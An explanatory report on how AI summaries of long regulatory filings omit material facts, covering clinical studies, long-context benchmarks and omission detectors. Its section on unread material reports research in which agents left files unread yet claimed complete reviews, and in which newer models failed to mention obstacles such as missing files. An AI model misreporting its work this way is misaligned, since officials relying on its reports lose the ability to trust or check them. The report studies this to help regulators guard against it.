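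In *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, Hudon (2026) calls omission arguably the most dangerous error in psychiatric reports for courts, because a report that leaves out one contrary fact can still appear balanced.

### Overgeneralised summaries of scientific papers

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured one type of distortion, overgeneralisation. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, mostly of abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and compared them with the originals. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people instead of those studied, used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action.

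One of the papers found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3, an open model from Meta, called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. This summary omitted the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, all of which a drug regulator would need.

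With all models combined, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. On 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 already had a generalised conclusion, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 produced 26 to 73 more such conclusions than the originals, depending on the model and prompt. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

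Peters and Chin-Yee also had three models summarise 100 full medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of research for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries than in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure, so it is possible to condense a paper without overgeneralising.

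When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion rose by about 90% compared with a plain request for a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate about why, but did not test their explanations. A lower temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, was associated with much less overgeneralising. A regulator could lower the temperature if its supplier allows it, but an instruction to be accurate may not help.

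These figures overstate how often a summary would mislead anyone. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as a generalisation, but few readers would decide differently because of it. The tests ended in March 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. In those tests, though, newer models generally did worse than older ones, so a regulator can't assume that an upgrade will fix the problem. The regulator could repeat the test on its own tool with papers from past applications.

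### How often each error occurs

Outside government, much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors can compare a summary with the patient's record. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected written comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries by GPT-4. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and "hallucination or erroneous information" five times. One summary omitted that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the source notes. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits, mainly the tool's context window of 8,192 tokens, far smaller than those of newer models.

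Other studies checked the summaries more systematically. In Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, two doctors reviewed each summary against the original note. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries by a model and by physicians, without telling the reviewers who or what had written each one. Hudon reports that study's errors by type.

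| Study | Author of the summaries | Sample | Omissions | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues | GPT-4 | 147 summaries with comments | 46 comments | 5 comments |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 emergency visits | in 50% of summaries | in 64% of summaries |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 | the same 100 visits | in 47% of summaries | in 42% of summaries |
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | GPT-4 Turbo | 100 hospital stays | 1.75 per summary | 0.23 per summary |
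| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | Physicians | the same 100 stays | 0.86 per summary | 0.31 per summary |
| Stanford | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 summaries with feedback | in 25% of summaries | in 2% of summaries |
| Lin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 hospital stays | in at least 24 of 25 summaries | not measured |

Omissions are more common than fabrications in every row that has figures for both, except the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. Physicians fabricated slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo but omitted about half as much. Fabrications were much rarer in the pilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro than in the tests of GPT-4. The studies used different records and reviewers, so the table doesn't establish a trend, but it fits Hudon's reading that fabrications have declined while omissions persist.

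The two studies of Gemini 2.5 Pro have very different omission rates. Physicians in the Stanford pilot gave feedback during their normal work and reported omissions in a quarter of the summaries. Lin and colleagues used software to find seemingly important sentences in each patient's record that were missing from the summary, then showed the ten strongest candidates to two clinicians. In 24 of the 25 cases, both clinicians confirmed at least one omission. The patients and prompts also differed, but the search method probably explains much of the gap, so a low omission rate may only reflect a less thorough search.

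Long inputs don't explain all of these omissions. The notes that Williams and colleagues used averaged about 800 words, less than two pages of the basin file, and GPT-4 still left out relevant findings from nearly half of them. The most common type of fabrication they found, with 15 cases, was GPT-4 filling in details that had been redacted to protect patients' privacy. A tool that summarises redacted planning comments could make the same mistake.

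Error rates are much lower per sentence than per summary. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences and found a fabrication rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The model was a version of GPT-4. If errors were independent, a 60-sentence summary would have a 59% chance of containing at least one fabrication at that rate.

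Studies also classify errors differently. Kahl and colleagues' main example of a hallucination is a summary that described a narrowed heart valve as "moderate" when the cardiologist's note had "severe", which is a distortion in the terms used here. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* has a similar case. A summary attributed a higher dose of a drug to worsening diabetes, when the dose was raised because the patient had tolerated the lower one. The rater called this a hallucination, although the higher dose was real and only the reason was wrong.

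None of these rates applies directly to regulatory filings. The newest model in the table dates from 2025, and hospital staff write notes to help the reader understand the patient, whereas much of a filing comes from a company that wants a permit. The studies support measuring omissions separately, but they are weaker evidence of how many omissions a given tool will make.

### Does an omission count mean anything without weights?

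Every summary has to leave things out, so a raw count of omissions arguably means little. Counting only material facts helps, because summaries are then not penalised for dropping standard wording, but material facts still differ greatly in importance. When a physician scored the errors in Williams and colleagues' GPT-4 summaries for potential harm, from 0 to 7, the omissions averaged only 0.67, so most were less serious than the figure of 47% suggests. But the average obscures the two most serious omissions, which scored 4, meaning potential for permanent harm. One summary had left out that staff activated the emergency procedure for a stroke, and the other had left out a measurement of pressure inside the eye.

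Weights help with this. If the chloride row has a weight of 10 and each of the other 39 material facts in the basin file has a weight of 1, the total weight is 49. The summary with 30 facts but no chloride row then has coverage of 30/49, or 61%, instead of 75%.

Even a weighted score can hide a serious omission. One summary might convey everything except the chloride row, and another might convey the row and 29 other facts. Both have weighted coverage of 39/49, or about 80%. If the row is the only fact that would stop the official from approving a leaking basin, the second summary is much safer. A regulator should look at the heaviest omitted fact as well as the coverage score.

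MED-OMIT, a measure for medical summaries that Lin and colleagues describe, weights each omitted fact by how much it changes a simulated diagnosis. This resembles the decision-based definition of materiality, except that a model rather than a doctor makes the diagnosis. Experts could set the weights instead, but they often disagree. Lin and colleagues' software flagged 250 possible omissions. At least one of two clinicians confirmed 141 of them, and both confirmed only 71. A coverage score based on one expert's list could change considerably with a different expert, so it would be sensible to have two people draw up lists independently and to report both scores.

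Adding up weights also fails for facts that are material only in combination, such as the repaired tear in the basin's liner and the unexplained drop in the liquid level. Each has zero weight by itself, so a summary could omit both without losing any coverage. To avoid this, whoever lists the material facts has to enter such a pair as a single item.

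## Why models miss content in long files

The summary of the basin file omits 10 of the 40 material facts, including the chloride reading. A fact can drop out at three points. The software may never send the model the passage that contains it, the model may receive the passage but leave the fact out, or the fact may appear in a summary of one part of the filing and disappear when the model merges the summaries. The fix depends on where the fact was lost, because a better model can't report a passage it never received, and better retrieval doesn't help if the merge drops the fact.

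### Passages that never reach the model

Missing uploads, content filters and redaction remove some passages early on. In a system that uses retrieval, selection then removes far more, because the software sends the model only the few dozen passages that rank highest for each question. If a system asks 40 questions about the basin file and keeps 50 passages for each, at most 2,000 of the 12,000 passages reach the model. The remaining 10,000 or more can't influence the summary, however good the model is.

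Because the cut-off depends on rank, a passage can be excluded when many others cover the same subject. Suppose 300 passages discuss groundwater, and the chloride row ranks 180th for the question "Has the basin affected groundwater?" The 50 places go to the passages worded most like the question, and many of those are the consultants' statements that it hasn't. In a shorter filing with only 40 passages on groundwater, the same row would probably have been included. An applicant could exploit this, but it also happens by accident in long technical reports.

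Even when extraction keeps a table intact, cutting the text into passages can separate the table's figures from their headings. If a table runs over three pages, the word "chloride", the units and the limit may appear only at the top of the first. A row from the third page then becomes a passage with only a well name and a number. A search for chloride won't find that passage, and even if the model received it, the model couldn't tell what the number measured. Developers can reduce the damage by repeating the headings in every passage they cut from a table.

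*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested question answering on texts of up to a million characters and required models to cite the sentences that supported their answers. It attributes the models' errors mainly to failure to find the evidence.

### Passages that the model receives but doesn't use

In much of the research on long inputs, researchers hide a fact, called a needle, in a large amount of other text and ask the model about it. They have varied this test to separate several causes of failure.

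One reason models miss content is its position in the file. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) gave models a question and a set of documents, and varied the position of the only document that contained the answer. It also asked models to look up single entries in a long list. As *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) recounts, accuracy was lowest when the relevant text was in the middle, and no model did equally well at every position. *Found in the Middle* (2024) traced the problem to attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. It reproduced the effect with Vicuna, a small open model, whose answers relied heavily on whichever document came first. Correcting the weights for position allowed the model to find relevant text in the middle, so it could recognise the right document, but position had outweighed relevance. These models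 are now several generations old.

NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models can find a needle that has no important words in common with the question. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to connect the opera house to the city. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, scored 36.7% on NoLiMa with 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with 32,000, which is about 48 pages of the basin file. On a more conventional question-answering task, its score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%.

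The chloride row is difficult for the same reason as the opera house example. It doesn't contain the words "leak" or "contamination", so the model has to infer that a high reading just downhill of a waste basin could mean either.

Similar but irrelevant passages also make models more likely to miss content. *UNREAL* (2026) always included the passage with the answer, along with either random passages or ones that a retrieval system ranked as close to the question. The similar passages lowered scores more than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as more passages were added. Filings are full of similar passages. The basin file might have hundreds of rows of chloride readings from other wells and years, nearly all within the limit. Retrieving 200 passages per question instead of 50 would make the important row more likely to reach the model, but it would also add more rows that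 resemble it.

Length is itself a cause of errors. In *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma, a company that makes retrieval software, tested 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation on simple tasks and found that they became less reliable as the input grew. One of the tasks was just to copy out text, according to a summary by ZenML. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer input hurts performance even when the model retrieves the relevant information perfectly, which implies that finding the right passage is not always enough.

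Most of these tests ask about one fact. To write a summary, a model has to consider every passage and decide whether it matters, which is more like counting than looking something up. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Oolong* by assembling long inputs from short texts that a model can easily classify one at a time. They asked questions such as how many texts belonged to each category or whether the mix changed after a certain date. They removed texts that two reference models both misclassified, so that difficult examples would not distort the totals. Most models still scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens (about 190 pages), even with partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. The models could classify the texts but had difficulty identifying the relevant ones and adding up the results.

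More reasoning didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-R1 often tried to label every item in turn and ran out of space. In a sample of 2,400 attempts, 56.3% contained no answer. Setting GPT-5 nano to reason harder made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

A model can also process a passage correctly and still leave it out, because it has learned to be brief. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes training the model to include only "the context that matters" in its outputs. This is useful in most office work, but the model's general sense of what matters may not match what a permitting statute requires an official to consider.

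### How much newer models have improved

Scores on lookup tests have risen sharply since most of that research was done. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on MRCR, in which a model has to find one item among several similar ones, such as the second poem on a given topic. With eight similar items, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on 256,000 to 512,000 tokens of text and 96.3% on 512,000 to a million. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 73.8% in the longer range. The programmer Simon Willison said OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the field's ongoing challenges.

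That is a reasonable reading for lookup. MRCR combines very long inputs with similar distractors, so length, position and lookalike passages probably cause far fewer lookup errors than they used to. But MRCR questions specify what to find, whereas an official who asks for a summary of the basin file doesn't mention chloride. Bertsch and colleagues classify MRCR as a test that doesn't require the model to use the whole input, and their own benchmark is closer to summarising. The newest models may do considerably better on it than the mostly 2025 models they tested, but a high MRCR score doesn't show that they do.

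### Facts lost in merging

Even the newest models can't read the whole basin file at once. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, accept at most 922,000 tokens of input, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋*, 2026). The basin file has about 2.7 million tokens. A system that reads all of it has to divide it into at least three parts, and many systems use much smaller parts.

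Suppose a system divides the file into 120 parts of 100 passages and writes 20 statements about each part, for a total of 2,400. The final summary has room for 60, so merging has to discard 39 of every 40 statements. The system might merge the 120 summaries ten at a time into 12, and then merge those into one, so a fact has to survive three rounds of writing. If each round keeps 95% of the material facts that reach it, about 34 of the 40 material facts remain.

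The losses are unlikely to be random. The consultants' view that groundwater is unaffected might appear in 30 of the 120 summaries and the chloride reading in only one, and a model that merges them is likely to treat the repeated point as the main finding. A distortion in one round can also lead to an omission in the next. If the first summary gives the chloride reading without the limit, the reading looks routine and the next round may drop it.

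Facts that are material only in combination, such as the repaired tear and the drop in liquid level, are especially likely to be omitted. If they are in different parts of the filing, the model may drop both before any step could combine them.

OpenAI describes a similar problem in long coding sessions. When a model's context window fills up, the software summarizes the session so far, a step known as compaction. The company acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an earlier fix failed. In Codex, its coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search the earlier text, including material that the notes don't cover. A regulator's system could also keep every partial summary and passage searchable while it merges the summaries. The merging model could then go back and check if it noticed a conflict, but there would be no conflict to notice if the first summary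 had already dropped the chloride reading.

### The arithmetic of completeness

When a file contains many material facts, a small chance of losing each one can create a large chance of losing at least one. If a system conveys each of the 40 material facts with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it conveys all 40 is p⁴⁰. With p = 0.95, this is about 13%. The system would average 95% coverage, losing two facts per summary, but about seven summaries in eight would omit at least one material fact.

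| Chance of conveying each fact | Average number of facts lost | Chance of losing none of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.995 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.9987 | 0.05 | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of losing none of 40 facts, the system has to convey each one with probability 0.95^(1/40), or about 0.9987, which means losing only about one fact in 780. If selection, use and merging are equally reliable, each has to keep about 99.96% of the facts that reach it.

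These requirements are far stricter than those of most benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scores an excellent 96.3% on the longest MRCR texts, but if the same rate applied to each material fact in a summary, the summary would include all 40 only 22% of the time. The true rate for summaries could be higher or lower, since MRCR measures something else.

Omissions are correlated because facts share documents, tables and processing steps. Suppose 40 facts are spread evenly across eight documents, and the system has a 5% chance of missing any given document entirely. It loses two facts on average, the same as if it had a 5% chance of missing each fact independently. The chance of losing none rises from about 13% to 0.95⁸, or about 66%, but any failure loses at least five facts together.

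Facts in the same document also tend to concern the same issue, so a summary that omits one may also omit the others that would have alerted the official to the issue. Suppose two wells showed high chloride and a summary had a 5% chance of omitting each reading. If the omissions were independent, both readings would be missing from one summary in 400. If both were in an appendix that the system uses or misses as a whole, they would be missing from one in 20.

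Correlation also limits the benefit of running the system twice and combining the summaries. If the two runs were independent, the chance of missing a given fact would fall from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of including all 40 would rise from 13% to 90%. But if the extraction software breaks a table, it will break it in both runs. Suppose such shared causes, each affecting a single fact, account for four of the five percentage points. The second run then removes nearly all of the remaining point but none of the four, and the chance of including all 40 facts rises only to about 19%. Changing the extraction software for the second run might therefore help more than changing the model.

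### Unread material that goes unreported

A summary can be incomplete without any sign of it. If an appendix is made up of scanned pages and text extraction returns nothing, the model may receive no indication that the appendix exists, in which case it can't report the gap. Software can catch this by comparing the number of pages in the filing with the number that produced text.

In an agent, the model decides which files to open and what to search for, and there is usually a record of what it read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' reports match that record in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models sets of files to review, with each set small enough to fit in the model's context window. Three of the five tasks used code and two used documents (one was to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief). The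 researchers planted defects in the files and asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line was enough for a file to count as read. The agent claimed that its review was complete in 52.8% of these runs and didn't disclose the gap in another 27.5%. In 17.8% of the runs where it did read from every file, it covered less than half of the lines.

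The agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Facts in an unread file therefore tend to be omitted together. The agents also missed 16.8% of the defects after reading the necessary lines, though the researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that read something from every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, but they at least warned the reader.

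Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, because a grader who sees only the final report can't tell whether the model finished the work or only claimed to. They didn't test this explanation.

These rates would overstate the problem in ordinary use. The researchers chose large, interconnected sets of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. That doesn't contradict the higher rates, because it counts only severe cases and is a share of all sessions, including those in which the agent had nothing to hide. Condensing a long filing is probably closer to the tests than to a typical coding session, because it mostly involves reading many documents.

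The models that Smyth and colleagues tested predate GPT-6, and OpenAI's results since then are mixed. In one OpenAI evaluation, GPT-6 Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the November models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays OpenAI's overall finding that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles.

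When a regulator uses the model, it might be unable to open an appendix. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. A regulator that uses the model through another product might have to write and test its own instructions. Taking the list of unread files from the system's logs, as Smyth and colleagues did, would be safer than relying on the model's account.

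### Do larger context windows and agents solve the problem?

Larger windows would remove some of these failures. A three-million-token window could hold the whole basin file, so no retrieval step or merge could lose the chloride row. The improvement on MRCR also suggests models will be good at looking things up in windows of that size. But the agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests left many files unread even though the files already fitted in the window.

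Giving a model the full text doesn't always produce the best output either. On LOFT, a set of long-context tasks, *UNREAL* found that supplying selected passages worked better than supplying the full text, at every amount of selection tested. Selection works when there is a specific question to guide it, but for a general summary it again risks never sending the model the chloride row.

Agents that reread the file can follow up on what they find. An agent that read the consultants' conclusion could search the monitoring data for readings that contradict it, though it would need some reason to look in a particular table. It also helps to divide the work among subagents, which are further instances of a model that each take on part of the task. In a controlled comparison, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to delegate to subagents and prohibited others from doing so. Delegation increased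 the share of runs that read something from every file. However, between 83% and 100% of the delegated reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap.

Letting ordinary software decide what the model reads is more reliable. A simple program can send the model every passage in turn, with table headings attached, and log each one. Bertsch and colleagues note that such a system could in theory solve their synthetic counting tasks. Ifeng gives the price of GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 per million input tokens, so one reading of the basin file would cost about $22, plus the cost of the repeated instructions and the output, which is modest for a major permit. Every passage that was extracted successfully would then reach the model, but the model could still dismiss facts that are material only in combination, unless a later step compared the passages.

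## Automatic checks for missing content

A program that sends every passage to the model ensures that the model receives the chloride row, but not that the summary includes it. Checking this requires comparing the finished summary with the filing, which takes software when the filing runs to 4,000 pages. Most omission detectors first estimate each passage's salience, meaning how much it deserves a place in the summary, and then test whether the summary covers the salient passages. Any that it doesn't cover are possible omissions.

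Testing coverage is easier than judging salience, because the software only has to check whether the summary conveys a given passage. Salience depends on the decision, the rest of the filing and what the official already believes. Two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions found by OmitEHR, Lin and colleagues' detector for hospital summaries, and both rejected 109 of them. They agreed on the reason for 68 of those rejections. In 59, the information wasn't important enough to include, and in only nine did the summary already cover it.

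Models also disagree with each other about importance. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two leading models graded the severity of the same clinical details and agreed little more than by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.66 with a written rubric, though that comparison used a different pair of models and different items. A regulator that wants consistent judgements of importance should probably write down what counts as serious.

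MED-OMIT, a 2023 measure, extracts individual facts from a doctor-patient conversation and uses a model judge to find those missing from an AI-written note. It weights each omission by its effect on a simulated diagnosis. CARE, a newer detector, uses model judges to score every source sentence for importance and coverage. Both need a model to judge importance again for each file, which gets expensive as files grow.

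### Learning salience from past summaries

OmitEHR avoids that problem by learning from summaries that doctors wrote before language models were in wide use. Lin and colleagues collected the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, which contained 2.9 million sentences. They had GPT-5-mini compare each sentence with the doctor's summary and label it as directly included (5.9%), indirectly related (30.5%) or not related (63.5%). They then trained a much smaller model to predict which sentences would get either of the first two labels. This model uses the wording of the sentence, the surrounding notes, and features such as the section heading and how often the sentence recurs.

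For a new admission, the small model ranks every sentence by salience. A model judge then compares the 100 highest-ranked sentences with the AI summary, using the same three labels, and OmitEHR reports those labelled "not related":

possible omissions = (100 most salient sentences) ∩ (sentences not related to anything in the summary)

Screening a summary takes under 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model score every sentence.

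In their blinded review of 25 summaries, the two clinicians also examined the ten highest-ranked candidates per summary from a pipeline that used GPT-5-mini to judge salience. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.32 from the GPT-5-mini pipeline. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.84 from OmitEHR and 0.68 from the other. The top candidate was about equally likely to be a real omission in either pipeline, so OmitEHR's advantage came from lower-ranked candidates.

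The evidence for the salience ranking is weaker. OmitEHR ranked a salient sentence above a non-salient one from the same admission 83% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 81% of the time. However, the labels came from GPT-5-mini, and OmitEHR had trained on labels of that kind. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher than OmitEHR, but the difference was not statistically significant.

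The cut-off at 100 matters more, because those 100 sentences contained only about 52% of the salient sentences in an admission, and the software never checks whether the summary covers the rest. Keeping 400 would have captured 92%. Lin and colleagues didn't measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because that would have required the clinicians to read about 580 sentences per admission. They also included no decoys among the candidates, so nobody knows how readily the clinicians would have confirmed a false one.

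Another problem is that OmitEHR treats sentences labeled "indirectly related" as covered. These sentences support a claim in the summary but add a value, a time or a method that the summary lacks. They made up a quarter of the 2,500 sentences it checked, and the clinicians were never shown them as candidate omissions. In the basin file, one passage says that the new liner will meet the standard if the company first drains the ground. If the summary says only that the liner will meet the standard, the passage could get this label, even though a regulator would want the check to report the missing condition.

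### What past officers' reports could teach

Planning authorities and environmental regulators have their own archives, which pair each old filing with an officer's report on it. A tool trained on these pairs could learn what officers in that field usually mention, such as objections from expert bodies, distances to homes and wells, and the conditions on similar permits. Lin and colleagues spent about 14 cents per admission on labelling, so the cost would probably be manageable even with much longer files.

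The tool would also learn what officers usually leave out. Shared habits matter more than random lapses, which differ from one officer to the next and partly cancel out over thousands of reports. If officers generally took groundwater findings from the consultants' main report and didn't open the appendices, the tool would learn that rows in appendix tables are rarely important.

OmitEHR's labels would make this worse. A sentence counts as not related if it supports no claim in the summary. Suppose an old report stated that groundwater was unaffected, but one reading in the filing suggested otherwise. The reading supports nothing in the report, so it would be labeled as unimportant in the training data. A regulator could add a fourth label for passages that contradict the report and treat them as salient.

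Human summaries are a poor standard to check against, even without shared habits of this kind. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes averaged about 11 discrepancies in one collection and 7 in the other, and more than half of all discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts.

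The most instructive cases would be those where an omission later came to light through an appeal, a quashed permission or a foreseeable leak. There are probably too few to train a model, but they would make good tests. A tool that ranks the omitted fact near the bottom in several such cases isn't ready for use.

### Changing a fact to see whether the summary depends on it

COVERAGE-TRACE, by Karkehabadi and colleagues, checks for omissions by changing facts in the source while keeping the summary the same. A language model can calculate how probable a summary is given a source text. Changing one fact in the source should make a summary that conveys the original fact less probable, with a smaller effect on a summary that omits it.

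For a source X and a summary S made up of T tokens s₁ to s_T, the average log-likelihood is

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

If X′ is the source with the fact changed, the summary's dependence on the fact is

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

The omission score is −Δ, averaged over up to three replacements, so a higher score is stronger evidence of an omission. In one example, the source says that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well, and the replacements are two thirds, one half and one third. Replacing the figure reduced the likelihood of a summary that repeats "nearly three quarters" more than the likelihood of one that says "a large share", as it should.

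Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary conveyed a chosen fact and the other omitted it. They report the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen summary with the omission scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. COVERAGE-TRACE achieved an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, depending on which of four open models calculated the likelihoods. The best alternative they tried, software that tests whether the summary implies the fact, achieved 0.64, though several of the alternatives were local adaptations of published methods. When they shuffled the replacements so that each source had the wrong fact changed, the AUROC fell to about 0.54, so the signal depends on the chosen fact.

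The score also depends heavily on wording. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source doesn't change the meaning but can still make a summary containing "simple" less probable. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the average effect of such paraphrases, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. The comparable unadjusted version, which uses a single replacement, scored 0.71 to 0.78. A regulator that relied on the raw score would risk penalising summaries that put the filing into plain English and favouring those that copy its phrases.

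Someone also has to choose which facts to test, so the method handles only the easier of the two steps. In these experiments, each source was at most 3,500 characters, roughly a page. Within those limits, the method could suit numbers, since the single-replacement version scored 0.89 on the 20 pairs that involved quantities. To test whether a summary includes the chloride reading, an analyst would change 410 in the source to, say, 180. A summary that reported 410 should then become less probable. The actual summary says that the consultants found no effect on groundwater, which fits a reading within the limit better, so it might even become more probable.

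### Asking a model what is missing

The most obvious check is to give a model the filing and the summary and ask what the summary leaves out. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a much easier version of this task. The researchers gave 14 models a text and a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted, and asked for the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, and the average test was about 5,000 tokens long, less than eight pages of the basin file.

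The F1 scores combined the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6% and o3-mini with 60.7%. No model scored above 40% on code. Yet when Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single lost fact may be especially hard to find.

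Fu and colleagues suspect that attention is the cause, because a model can attend to an inserted line but not to a deleted one. In support, marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning mode, from 66.9% to 83.3%. That remedy can't be used on a summary, because marking the gaps requires knowing where they are.

The leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists only the original models, but *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on contracts and other texts for models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The study also tested texts with spaces inserted inside words, an error that poor scanning software makes. GPT-5.2 generally scored highest. All three models did worst when the damage was moderate, and partly recovered when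 a space separated every letter. Moderate damage is typical of scanned documents, so an old appendix may be harder for a model to check than a clean one, even if a person can read it easily.

False alarms are a problem too. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran AbsenceBench and examined 887 texts missing 3.8 lines on average. The model listed 13 lines as missing per text with the original instructions and 26 with more generic instructions.

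The models in these tests are now well behind the best, and an agent that can run code could get a perfect score by comparing the two texts line by line. That method doesn't help with a summary, which drops most of its source on purpose and rewords the rest. Fu and colleagues warn that solving AbsenceBench wouldn't show that a model can handle omissions in general.

The benchmark built by Fox and colleagues is closer to the regulator's problem. It pairs complete medical notes with copies that contain a single error. The copy omits a fact in 293 of the test pairs and has added or altered content in 202. Fox and colleagues tested eight simple designs for a model judge that reads the consultation transcript and the note. Depending on the design, the judges scored the flawed copy below the complete note in 79–94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50–63% of pairs with an omission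 (with ties counted as half), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Telling the judge to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes overall. Judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on both faithfulness and completeness flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. Combining eight answers to the same question helped only slightly. A Gemini judge did better on single notes than the GPT judge used for most of the tests, but it too was much worse at detecting omissions than other errors. PlanAI's checking model also compares each summary with its source, so it may be better at catching fabrications than omissions.

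### Replacing one open question with many closed ones

The checks that worked better in these tests first listed the facts in the transcript without looking at the note, then determined whether the note contained each one. On a held-out part of the benchmark, this procedure ranked 79% of the omission pairs correctly, compared with 57% for a plain judge that gave one overall score. Giving the plain judge a list of facts but still asking for one score raised its result to only 63%, and also allowing it more reasoning raised it to 70%. Most of the improvement therefore came from judging each fact separately.

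The table shows how often five checks flagged notes when no complete version was available for comparison. A regulator wouldn't have one either.

| Check tested by Fox and colleagues | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Checklist of about 25 items, written for each consultation | 67.7% | 50.9% |
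| List of about 62 facts, flagging any that the note doesn't fully cover | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| List of facts graded by severity, flagging only missing critical facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt that lists the facts and then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

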